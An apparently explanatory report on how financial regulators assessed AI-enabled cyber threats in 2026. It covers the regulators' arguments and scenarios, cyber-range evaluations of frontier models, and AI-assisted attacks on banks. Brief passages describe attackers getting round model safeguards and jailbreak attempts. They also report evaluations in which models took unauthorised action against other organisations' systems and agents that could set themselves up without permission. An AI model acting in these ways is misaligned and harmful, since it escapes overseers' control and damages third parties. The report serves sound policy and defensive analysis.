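# Financial regulators and AI-enabled cyber threats: simultaneous disruption across firms and the push for coordinated defence

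## Who watches over financial stability, and when did AI hacking become their concern?

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance under stress. Central banks, regulators and a few international bodies share the job of protecting it. Since the 2008 crisis, they have worried mostly about how much capital banks hold, who has lent to whom, and what happens when asset prices fall. They were also concerned about cyberattacks, which quickly became a higher priority in 2026 because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models had become so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the authorities began to doubt whether firms could fix those weaknesses in time. Financial firms also run much of the same software and rent many of the same services, so a single weakness could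 cause correlated disruption, meaning simultaneous outages at several firms from a shared cause.

### A bank, its payment system and its cloud provider

A mid-sized bank might let its customers send money through an app. The bank's program checks each order and passes it to the national payment system. That system is a financial market infrastructure, the industry term for a shared system that clears, settles or records payments and trades. The program runs on computers that the bank rents from a cloud provider, which rents similar machines to a dozen other banks.

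Suppose the part of the program that reads payment messages has a mistake. When a message is longer than the programmer expected, the excess spills into a stretch of memory where it can change what the program does next. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. A password left at its factory setting is another example. To use the mistake, an attacker still has to write a message that spills over in exactly the right way. A working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage is called an exploit. Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits both used to take rare skill. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a scheme to secure widely used software, gives this as the reason many flaws go unnoticed for years.

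A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Who can write it depends on where the flaw is. The bank's own staff can correct a program they wrote, but the bank must wait for the vendor to fix a program it bought, and if the flaw is in the cloud provider's systems, the bank can do little except ask for a fix. Once the patch is ready, someone still has to check that payments go through with it installed, choose a quiet hour to install it, and be able to undo it if it fails.

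A firm's exposure window runs from when attackers can first use a vulnerability until the firm fixes it. Suppose attackers have a working exploit on 1 March, the vendor releases a patch on 8 March and a bank installs it on 20 March. The bank's window is 19 days, of which it controlled only the last 12. A competitor that installs the same patch on 10 March has a window of nine days. The window can also open before any defender knows about the flaw. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's developers don't know about it.

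The age of a flaw is different from the length of exposure. One of Anthropic's examples had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. If no attacker knew about it in that time, nobody was exposed in the sense used here, though it is hard to be sure what attackers knew.

Because some attacks will get through, firms need operational resilience, the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to their services. In *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set out expectations it can check firms against. Each firm is expected to identify its important business services, those whose disruption could harm customers, the firm or financial stability. For each one, it sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it judges tolerable, usually stated as a length of time.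 At the example bank, sending customers' payments would qualify as an important business service, but the room-booking system would not. If the bank sets a one-day tolerance for payments, it must be able to restore them within a day under severe but plausible disruption, which could well include losing the cloud provider.

Setting a tolerance therefore means assuming that something has already gone wrong, whether the cause was a hacker or a flood. For the most critical payments, the authorities have not left the number to each firm. A member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in a 2026 speech that firms must be able to make these payments on the intended date even during severe disruption. They also need a tested alternative for cases where restoring the service would be impossible or would itself harm financial stability. For instance, a bank that reconnects to the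 payment system while its records are still corrupt could pass the errors on.

### Who can do what

The body with the widest view is the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20, a group of large economies, created it after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions with international institutions and standard-setters (FSB, 2026). Its decisions are not binding and create no legal obligations, according to a notice at the front of its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Its influence comes from its members, who write what they have agreed into their own rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is better known for lending to countries in trouble, but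 it also reviews its members' financial systems and publishes advice. Neither body could inspect or fine the example bank.

Other institutions watch over the whole financial system of a single jurisdiction. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has a statutory duty to identify, monitor and act against systemic risks. By law it must publish a Financial Stability Report twice a year. It sets a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times and may run down in bad ones. It can also make recommendations to supervisors and, in some areas, give them directions. The EU's counterpart, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), dates from 2010 and has weaker powers. It issues warnings and recommendations, and those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, led by the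 Treasury Secretary, does similar work.

Supervisors have direct power over individual banks. They can examine a bank, demand information, order it to fix problems and penalise it if it does not. The UK has two main supervisors. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks since 2014 and leaves most of the smaller ones to national authorities. The United States divides the work among several agencies, chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

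The example bank has a supervisor, and its payment system does too, because the Bank of England oversees the main British market infrastructures itself. But the cloud provider is not a financial firm, and supervisors have traditionally reached it only through the banks that rent from it. British law now allows the Treasury to designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system as a critical third party, which puts it under direct oversight. The authorities published the rules in November 2024. A year later, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any suppliers.

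Some of the same people hold posts at several of these institutions. Andrew Bailey is Governor of the Bank of England, sits on the FPC and chairs the FSB. The heads of the PRA and the FCA also sit on the FPC. Similar warnings from the FSB, the Bank and the British supervisors are therefore not wholly independent evidence.

### Cyber risk and AI before 2026

The FSB had worked on cyberattacks for years without much reference to AI. It published a common vocabulary for the subject in 2018 and 49 practices for responding to incidents in 2020 (FSB, *Cyber Resilience*). In 2023 it updated the vocabulary as part of an effort to make incident reporting more consistent across countries (FSB, 2023). Its work on AI was separate and began with a 2017 report on machine learning in financial services.

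The two tracks met in November 2024, in one item of a list. Returning to the subject of its 2017 report, the FSB (2024) picked out four ways in which AI could increase systemic risk:

- dependence on outside suppliers, and the concentration of business in a few of them
- market correlations, where many firms rely on similar models or data and so buy and sell together
- cyber risk
- model risk, data quality and governance, which is roughly the danger of acting on outputs that nobody at the firm can properly check

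By "vulnerabilities", the FSB means weak points in the financial system, not flaws in software. Most of those it listed concern financial firms' own use of AI, such as which tools they use, who they buy them from and how well they understand them. It dealt with fraud and disinformation separately. A bank that used no AI had less reason to worry about most of the list. The 2026 concern applies to that bank too, because attackers can use AI against a firm that has none.

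The FSB returned to the list in its report of October 2025, written at the request of South Africa, then holder of the G20 presidency. This time it asked how authorities could monitor AI adoption and the weaknesses that might result. It surveyed its members and received 28 responses. On cyber risk, many of the authorities collected data on incidents in general, and several had asked firms about weaknesses related to AI. The report's case study, however, was about supplier concentration in generative AI. Fewer than half of the respondents gathered monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Annual monitoring may have been reasonable for tracking how banks adopt new tools, but it was poorly suited to a change in attackers' abilities that would become public six months later. In his covering letter, as summarised by the FSB (2025), Bailey presented the report as one of four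 deliverables, alongside papers on cross-border payments, crypto-assets and the implementation of earlier reforms.

The balance is similar in the Bank of England's December 2025 report. Its summary features AI prominently as a market risk. The FPC thought AI companies' share prices were stretched and noted how fast the sector was borrowing. The summary gives geopolitical tension as the reason to expect more cyberattacks. AI comes up as a cyber risk in a late chapter on structural change, where the FPC supported further work on "emerging risks from AI and quantum computing". The chapter also cites a September 2025 statement in which the G7 Cyber Expert Group, a forum of financial authorities from seven large economies, encouraged governments to monitor the subject and work on it with industry and academics.

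The British authorities did take cyberattacks seriously. Financial firms had consistently named them among the largest risks in the Bank of England's regular survey, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on the subject, reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 the year before. The FPC had also run two cyber stress tests, desk exercises in which volunteer firms work out how they would respond to a severe disruption. The 2022 test covered corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, and the 2024 test covered the loss of firms' connection to the system that settles trades in government debt. The FPC member who gave the 2026 speech had said in another speech a year earlier that AI might strengthen attackers and could also help defenders, but the threat was not yet seen as particularly urgent.

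### April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and released it only to selected organisations. In a letter to the G20 that month, summarised by the FSB (2026), Bailey singled out sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit for closer monitoring. The IMF published *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) on 7 May. On 15 May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, which reinforced existing expectations without adding new ones. The FSB's members met in London on 1 June and named powerful frontier models and the conflict in the Middle East as two new developments complicating the outlook. On 30 June the IMF published a longer staff note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the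 Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that advances in frontier AI had increased risks to financial stability. The Bank also opened a forum that month where authorities and firms with access to advanced models could share information. Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 31 August, and this time, according to the FSB (2026), he warned of frontier AI and highlighted its effect on cyber risk.

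On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its strongest models. The same month a joint group of British firms and authorities rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In November the FCA, the PRA and the Bank opened a consultation on how firms should manage cyber risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). The Bank's next Financial Stability Report, published on 26 November, included plans to add a frontier AI scenario to the 2027 cyber stress test. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that Bailey called for international cooperation on testing new models when the report was released. On 1 December Nikhil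 Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned in a speech that the UK financial sector was not ready for a crisis set off by cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. The authorities had scheduled their own exercise for later that month, to practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once.

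## What do the financial stability bodies fear?

The warnings that authorities issued in 2026 differ in tone, but nearly all of them rest on the same argument:

1. Frontier AI models find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. Attackers can therefore strike before defenders have made repairs.
3. Financial firms run much of the same software and rely on many of the same suppliers.
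4. One flaw, or one supplier's failure, can therefore hit many firms at the same time.
5. When many firms go down together, the financial system is at risk, and not only the firms.

The argument has two gaps. Faster hacking gives attackers a lead only if they can get hold of the models and if defenders, who can use the same models, still can't repair their systems in time. An outage at many firms endangers the financial system only if people can't wait for the lost services or get them elsewhere. The authorities know about both gaps and disagree mostly about the size of the attackers' lead.

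Adrian and colleagues, giving their own views and not the IMF's, argued that the danger comes from scale and doesn't require a new kind of attack. AI lets attackers use familiar techniques faster, more often and against more targets, so a weakness that would once have caused trouble at one institution may now do so at many within a short period.

### How confident is each body?

The IMF set out most of the argument in May. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), which the ESRB's General Board adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July, has the strongest wording. The board called frontier AI a "paradigm shift" in cybersecurity. The ESRB explains its reasoning at greater length in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In June it also raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March.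 The Bank of England published the FPC's assessment in July, and the FSB (2026) released Bailey's letter to the G20 on 31 August.

| Step | IMF, May | ESRB, June | Bank of England, July | FSB, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI makes hacking faster and cheaper | Yes, "dramatically" | Yes; models rival leading human experts | Yes in tests, but not yet shown against well-defended targets | It "may" |
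| 2. Attackers act before defenders repair | Yes, though some buffers remain for now | Yes, in the short to medium term | Depends on three uncertainties | Firms should prepare for more flaws and faster patching |
| 3. Firms share software and suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Many firms can be hit together | More likely than before | More likely than before | Possible even if large firms adapt well | Firms should prepare for it |
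| 5. The system is at risk | Potentially | Yes | Yes, and the risk has grown | Confidence could suffer system-wide |

Nobody disputes that firms share software and suppliers, but even a single authority has varied in how certain it sounds about what the models can do. In their joint statement in May, the UK Treasury, the Bank and the FCA said without qualification that current models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. By July the Bank was more guarded. It relied on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, and noted that nobody was actively defending the networks in those tests.

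The ESRB's two documents differ in a similar way. In its warning, the ESRB credited the models with "fully automated" attacks on complex systems. In the longer report, it explained in a footnote that the whole attack chain is not autonomous, but that attackers can build the models into a pipeline that then runs without human intervention. It also acknowledged in the report that data on real-world use were limited. The warning, which is shorter and more official, omits both qualifications.

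According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, Bailey wrote in his August letter that for the financial system "the most immediate concern" was the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk. The phrase reached the headlines. In the FSB's own summary, it comes in a passage about frontier AI, after warnings about sovereign debt, private credit and borrowing to buy shares, so the more natural reading is that cyber risk is the most pressing of the problems that frontier AI brings. Martin instead took it to mean the most immediate concern facing global finance as a whole. Bailey also hedged his claim about the technology, writing that frontier AI "may" be able to change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

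Bailey (2026) had already used that phrase in a letter of 9 July to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The bodies share evidence as well as people. The Bank's July report cites the IMF on shared dependencies, and the Bank, the ESRB and the IMF staff all rely on AISI's tests and Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos.

### Who gains from AI, and for how long?

The ESRB expected attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, for reasons that have as much to do with how banks work as with the AI models. An attacker can use a working exploit at once, but a bank takes longer to fix the flaw, partly because regulators impose rules on how it manages changes. The bank may also depend on an open-source project that can't keep up with reported flaws. Some of its systems are so old that their designers hardly considered security. Over a longer period, the ESRB expected defenders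 to gain more than attackers, as they had after earlier technological shifts. It expected those gains to arrive gradually over "the next few years" but gave no date for when defenders would catch up.

The IMF also thought attackers were ahead, but in May it named two buffers. Few people had access to the strongest models, and the closed, specialised software that financial firms use is harder to target than open-source code, which anyone can read. The IMF expected both buffers to wear away quickly as developers trained more models and some models leaked. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF wrote that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code written in programming languages that few human attackers know, which would weaken the second buffer. But later in the same note, they listed AI's more limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor.

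The Bank was the least willing to name a winner. In July the Bank of England thought that defenders might, for now, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers did, because developers restricted access or put safeguards on their models. In the letter to the Treasury Committee, Bailey listed the factors that were holding the danger back:

- Models had succeeded in simulated environments, which does not show that they can reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world.
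- Other evidence suggested that they still struggled to operate reliably, persistently and covertly in more demanding conditions.
- They could be costly to run at scale, which might deter attackers with little money.
- Developers gave only trusted partners access to the most powerful versions.
- People seemed so far to have used the models mainly to find and fix flaws.

Bailey did not expect these limits to hold indefinitely. Models had already overcome several obstacles sooner than experts predicted. The safeguards against misuse were not fully reliable, and he cited expert evidence that the same abilities would eventually spread more widely.

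Part of the list was out of date within two months. A few days after Bailey's letter to the G20, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Out-Law News reports in *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* that, according to OpenAI, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added that it had strengthened its protections against harmful use, so the limit on access had not disappeared. But the reassurance about well-defended targets was much weaker than in July.

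The ESRB and the Bank disagree less than they appear to, because the ESRB was mostly describing how long repairs take, while the Bank was describing who could use the best models. Even if a bank has a better model than its attackers, they can exploit a flaw before the bank finishes testing the patch. Still, "decisive" was a stronger word than the limited real-world data available to the ESRB in June could support.

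Later figures helped the ESRB's case. In October the IMF reported that in over 70% of cases so far in 2026, software providers had had almost no time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year before, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The figure measures how quickly attackers exploited flaws, not how many they exploited. At the end of August, Martin noted that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches but that widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws had not yet appeared.

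### The FPC's three scenarios

Since nobody could settle who would have the advantage, the FPC outlined three scenarios. They differ in how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get them, and how quickly firms speed up finding and fixing flaws.

The Bank of England thought restricting access to AI models would delay misuse but probably not prevent it. Attackers might get around a model's safeguards, take over a legitimate user's account or steal the model itself. The cost of running models has also been falling. Attackers could also turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Bank cited evidence that these trailed the best closed models by only four to eight months and that their safeguards were often easy to remove. Because they are also cheaper to run, they could become dangerous before they match the best closed models.

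In the **best case**, the models do not rapidly gain further offensive abilities, and those abilities do not spread quickly. Major firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them at scale, so the backlog of unfixed flaws stays broadly stable. The main problem is the strain of patching continuously and under pressure. Some fixes cause outages, and the work takes money and staff away from other investment. Firms may also come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence, which would be a new form of concentration. Attacks on businesses outside finance could leave some of them short of cash and struggling to service their debts, but the FPC assumed that the effect on banks would be limited.

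In the alternative case, the models improve further but still can't carry out reliable, fully autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets. Large firms, major suppliers and the authorities adapt well, while smaller firms and less established providers lag behind. The danger comes from what firms have in common. An attacker might break into a small supplier that many firms use, or the supplier might shut down its service as a precaution. Several firms might also struggle at once to patch and restore connected systems. Disruption in energy or telecoms could spread quickly to finance.

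In the worst case, AI models improve rapidly in ways that particularly help attackers, and malicious actors get them soon, through leaks or fast progress in open-weight models. Firms don't keep up, and known but unfixed flaws increase sharply, including in outside software that much of the sector uses. Attackers could then exploit the same or similar weaknesses at several firms or suppliers at once. Firms might have to install patches before testing them properly, and suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at the same time. Disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. If nobody could tell at the time how bad the damage was, confidence in the wider financial system might suffer too.

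In all three cases, firms have to patch much more often and much faster than they did before 2026, so the FPC expected more errors and disruption even in the best case.

The alternative case matters most for policy because in it many firms can be disrupted at once even though most large firms do what supervisors ask. If the FPC is right that this could happen, supervisors can't remove the danger by strengthening each bank on its own.

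### Disruption without an attack

Bailey told the Treasury Committee that a larger flow of newly found flaws could also become a source of systemic risk without malicious use, because firms and suppliers would have to change their systems much more often. Any of those changes could break something. The FPC pointed to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and reported fixing 423 bugs in it in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.

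According to the ESRB, if too many critical patches arrive at once, a firm must either stay exposed while it tests them or cut the testing and risk an outage. To show how far a fault in widely used software can reach, the ESRB cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update, rather than an attack, crashed computers around the world. The incident cost the 500 largest American companies alone over $5 billion, according to estimates.

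The ESRB, though, sees this strain mainly as a consequence of attackers moving faster, and every scenario in its report involves an attacker. The IMF's May analysis is also almost entirely about attacks, although Adrian and colleagues cite two outages in central banks' payment systems, in Britain in 2023 and the euro area in 2025, as evidence that operational trouble can spill into core markets. Bailey's August letter covered both dangers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he urged firms to prepare for new operational problems if their testing and recovery could not keep up with faster patching.

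Unlike most of the other bodies, the ESRB also distinguished "systematic" risk, where attackers hit many institutions independently and the damage adds up, from "systemic" risk, where the attacks together impair the financial system itself. Ten banks that each suffer a separate ransomware attack in the same month might have no supplier or flaw in common. But if customers conclude that small banks are unsafe, the effect on the system could still be serious. This could happen with only steps 1 and 2 of the argument, plus a loss of confidence.

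### How far does geopolitics come into it?

The Bank of England's July chapter on frontier AI treated geopolitics as background, noting in one sentence that international tension makes cyberattacks more likely and that these attacks could coincide with other stresses. The ESRB saw geopolitics as a large part of the problem.

Almost all leading AI developers are in the United States or China. The ESRB named only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, the French company Mistral. Developers first gave access to the new models mainly to American institutions. They later included some European ones, but not from every member state. Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls. The ESRB concluded that European firms could not count on early access to future models, and that a foreign government might use access as leverage. It also worried that if investors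 came to see European finance as poorly defended, funding costs would rise and business would move elsewhere.

The ESRB built its three hypothetical scenarios around who attacks and why, and attached no probabilities to them.

- **Criminals seeking money.** They attack small banks, investment firms and crypto-asset businesses. Some crypto firms go bankrupt and the authorities have to step in to wind up one bank. Customers move their deposits from smaller banks to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the smaller ones.
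- **States seeking information.** Within three months, foreign intelligence services have hidden footholds in most large EU banks and financial authorities. Everything keeps working. Over the following years, European banks lose business to foreign competitors who know their plans.
- **A state seeking disruption.** It attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems together while running a disinformation campaign. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals and activists can join in.

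Only the last of these scenarios follows the numbered argument to its end. The spying scenario involves no outage, and the harm to smaller banks in the criminal one comes largely from frightened customers. The ESRB considered a wider range of dangers than the FPC did, and some of them concern Europe's place in the world more than financial stability as defined in the earlier documents.

The IMF and the FSB focused more on differences between countries than on rivalry between them. The IMF thought attackers might single out emerging and developing economies because their defences are weaker. Bailey warned in his G20 letter that differences in laws, defences and recovery capabilities could let an incident in one jurisdiction cause damage in others, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He added that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing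 the release of advanced models.

### What changed in the autumn?

The IMF's October article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) lists three growing risks, which are an AI-driven market correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. The Business Times reports that Vamvakidis told the press briefing each risk might be manageable on its own but could set off weaknesses elsewhere in the system. This emphasis differs from the one in May. A cyberattack that markets could absorb in a calm month might do much more harm when heavily indebted investors are already selling. The evidence on the system's exposure to cyber threats is incomplete, and Vamvakidis described that exposure as "known and very much unknown", according to Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats*.

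By then another of the argument's assumptions, that a person or a government decides to attack, had started to look doubtful. In July the FPC had drawn some comfort from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had concluded that AI companies' internal agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) plausibly had the means to set themselves up somewhere without permission, but could not do so robustly. Martin reports that by the end of August, evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had led to models taking unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Restricting access to trusted users does not address this problem, because it arose without anyone stealing or misusing a model.

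In November the FPC turned to agents that financial firms deploy themselves. Many agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators can respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The reasoning resembles step 4, except that the disruption comes from similar behaviour rather than a shared flaw. The FSB had already listed such market correlations in 2024. The concern also applies to cyberattacks, since agents that move money automatically could respond to news of an outage with a rush of withdrawals.

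The FPC thought firms still made only limited use of agents in functions that matter to the whole system. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are now running simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios, to see what they do when they trade with one another.

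## How well can AI models attack real systems?

Much of the public evidence on whether an AI model can break into a company comes from cyber ranges, which are practice networks that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. Testers place a model on one machine, give it a target elsewhere in the network and record how far it gets. Ranges test more than shorter hacking puzzles, which cover one skill at a time, because the model has to connect dozens of steps over many hours and recover when one fails.

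Most ranges don't include a security team, which at a real bank would watch for odd behaviour and could cut a suspicious machine off from the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the institute's ranges had no active defenders and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The tests also started with the attacker already inside the network, so they didn't measure how hard it is to get in.

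### AISI's results from April to December

AISI's April results came from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The designers had planted weaknesses in the network, so the attack was known to be possible. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

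A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished twice as often as the earlier one. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around industrial equipment. Both versions had the same name, so counting only new releases would miss the improvement.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
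| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also measures the spring models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks and it had only six that would take an expert eight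 hours or more.

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the test, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network has separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and its machines run security software. Nobody planted a way in. AISI gave the models one goal, to gain administrator control over the research part, without telling them how to do it.

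Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was there to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

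AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access than it intended. They still had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. This is still bad news for banks, since attackers have other ways of getting a foothold. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that intrusions run by human operators against financial institutions had risen 43% in two years, as attackers used trusted identities and online business software.

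Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network used in the test may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

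### What happens on real software?

The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, so its results cover some of what cyber ranges miss. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. These are large gains for one generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, whereas it never failed a completed run on Zero Energy.

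OpenAI's own tests gave more cause for concern. GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days without help and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI had said before the release that it could not rule out "Critical", the top cyber rating in its safety framework. A model qualifies for this rating if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion more than the first, so a model could plausibly qualify for the rating and still fail every Elite challenge.

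### Which of the July limits still hold?

In the July letter, Bailey listed reasons to think that the danger was still limited, of which the point about cost has held up least well. If real targets cost no more to attack than the simulated one, at $168 a run, an attacker who succeeded once in 100 attempts would spend about $17,000 per successful break-in. Cost was already a weak obstacle when Bailey wrote. In a July comparison, AISI put a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for two of Anthropic's Opus models and at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much weaker open-weight model.

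Bailey had also said that models struggled to operate reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding conditions. The two Astra models finished all 23 of their completed runs, some of which lasted well over a day, so reliability no longer limits them much on a network like this one. It is still unknown whether they can stay hidden, because nobody was looking for them. This is probably the most important open question for large banks, which employ people to watch their networks around the clock. The caveat about simulated environments still applies, but it is less reassuring now that the simulated network is hardened.

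Access is looser than it was in July. The public can use GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, and in OpenAI's tests the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker can keep trying, although not every attempt that avoids a refusal produces something useful. Bailey's last point was that people had so far used the most advanced models mainly for defence. Criminals and spies were already using less advanced ones.

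### What did AI do in real attacks on finance?

In September 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and said that only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, an accusation the Chinese embassy called "unfounded speculation". People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. AI mostly added labour. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers relied heavily on publicly available tools and that Anthropic found no evidence of custom malware.

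The clearest case in banking is a series of attacks on South Korean banks. From late September 2026, at least nine banks either disclosed that attackers had targeted them or were named in local press reports of attacks. Shinhan Bank said attackers had obtained personal information on about 25,000 customers, and Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people.

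CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the suspect behind the campaign was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money. The attacker's main tool was Artex, a free AI agent that a Chinese engineer had published for security testing. Artex needs an external model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that it ran mainly on one from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, in some sessions with other companies' models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. In the requests to Claude that CrowdStrike described, the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data and sought help with a résumé.

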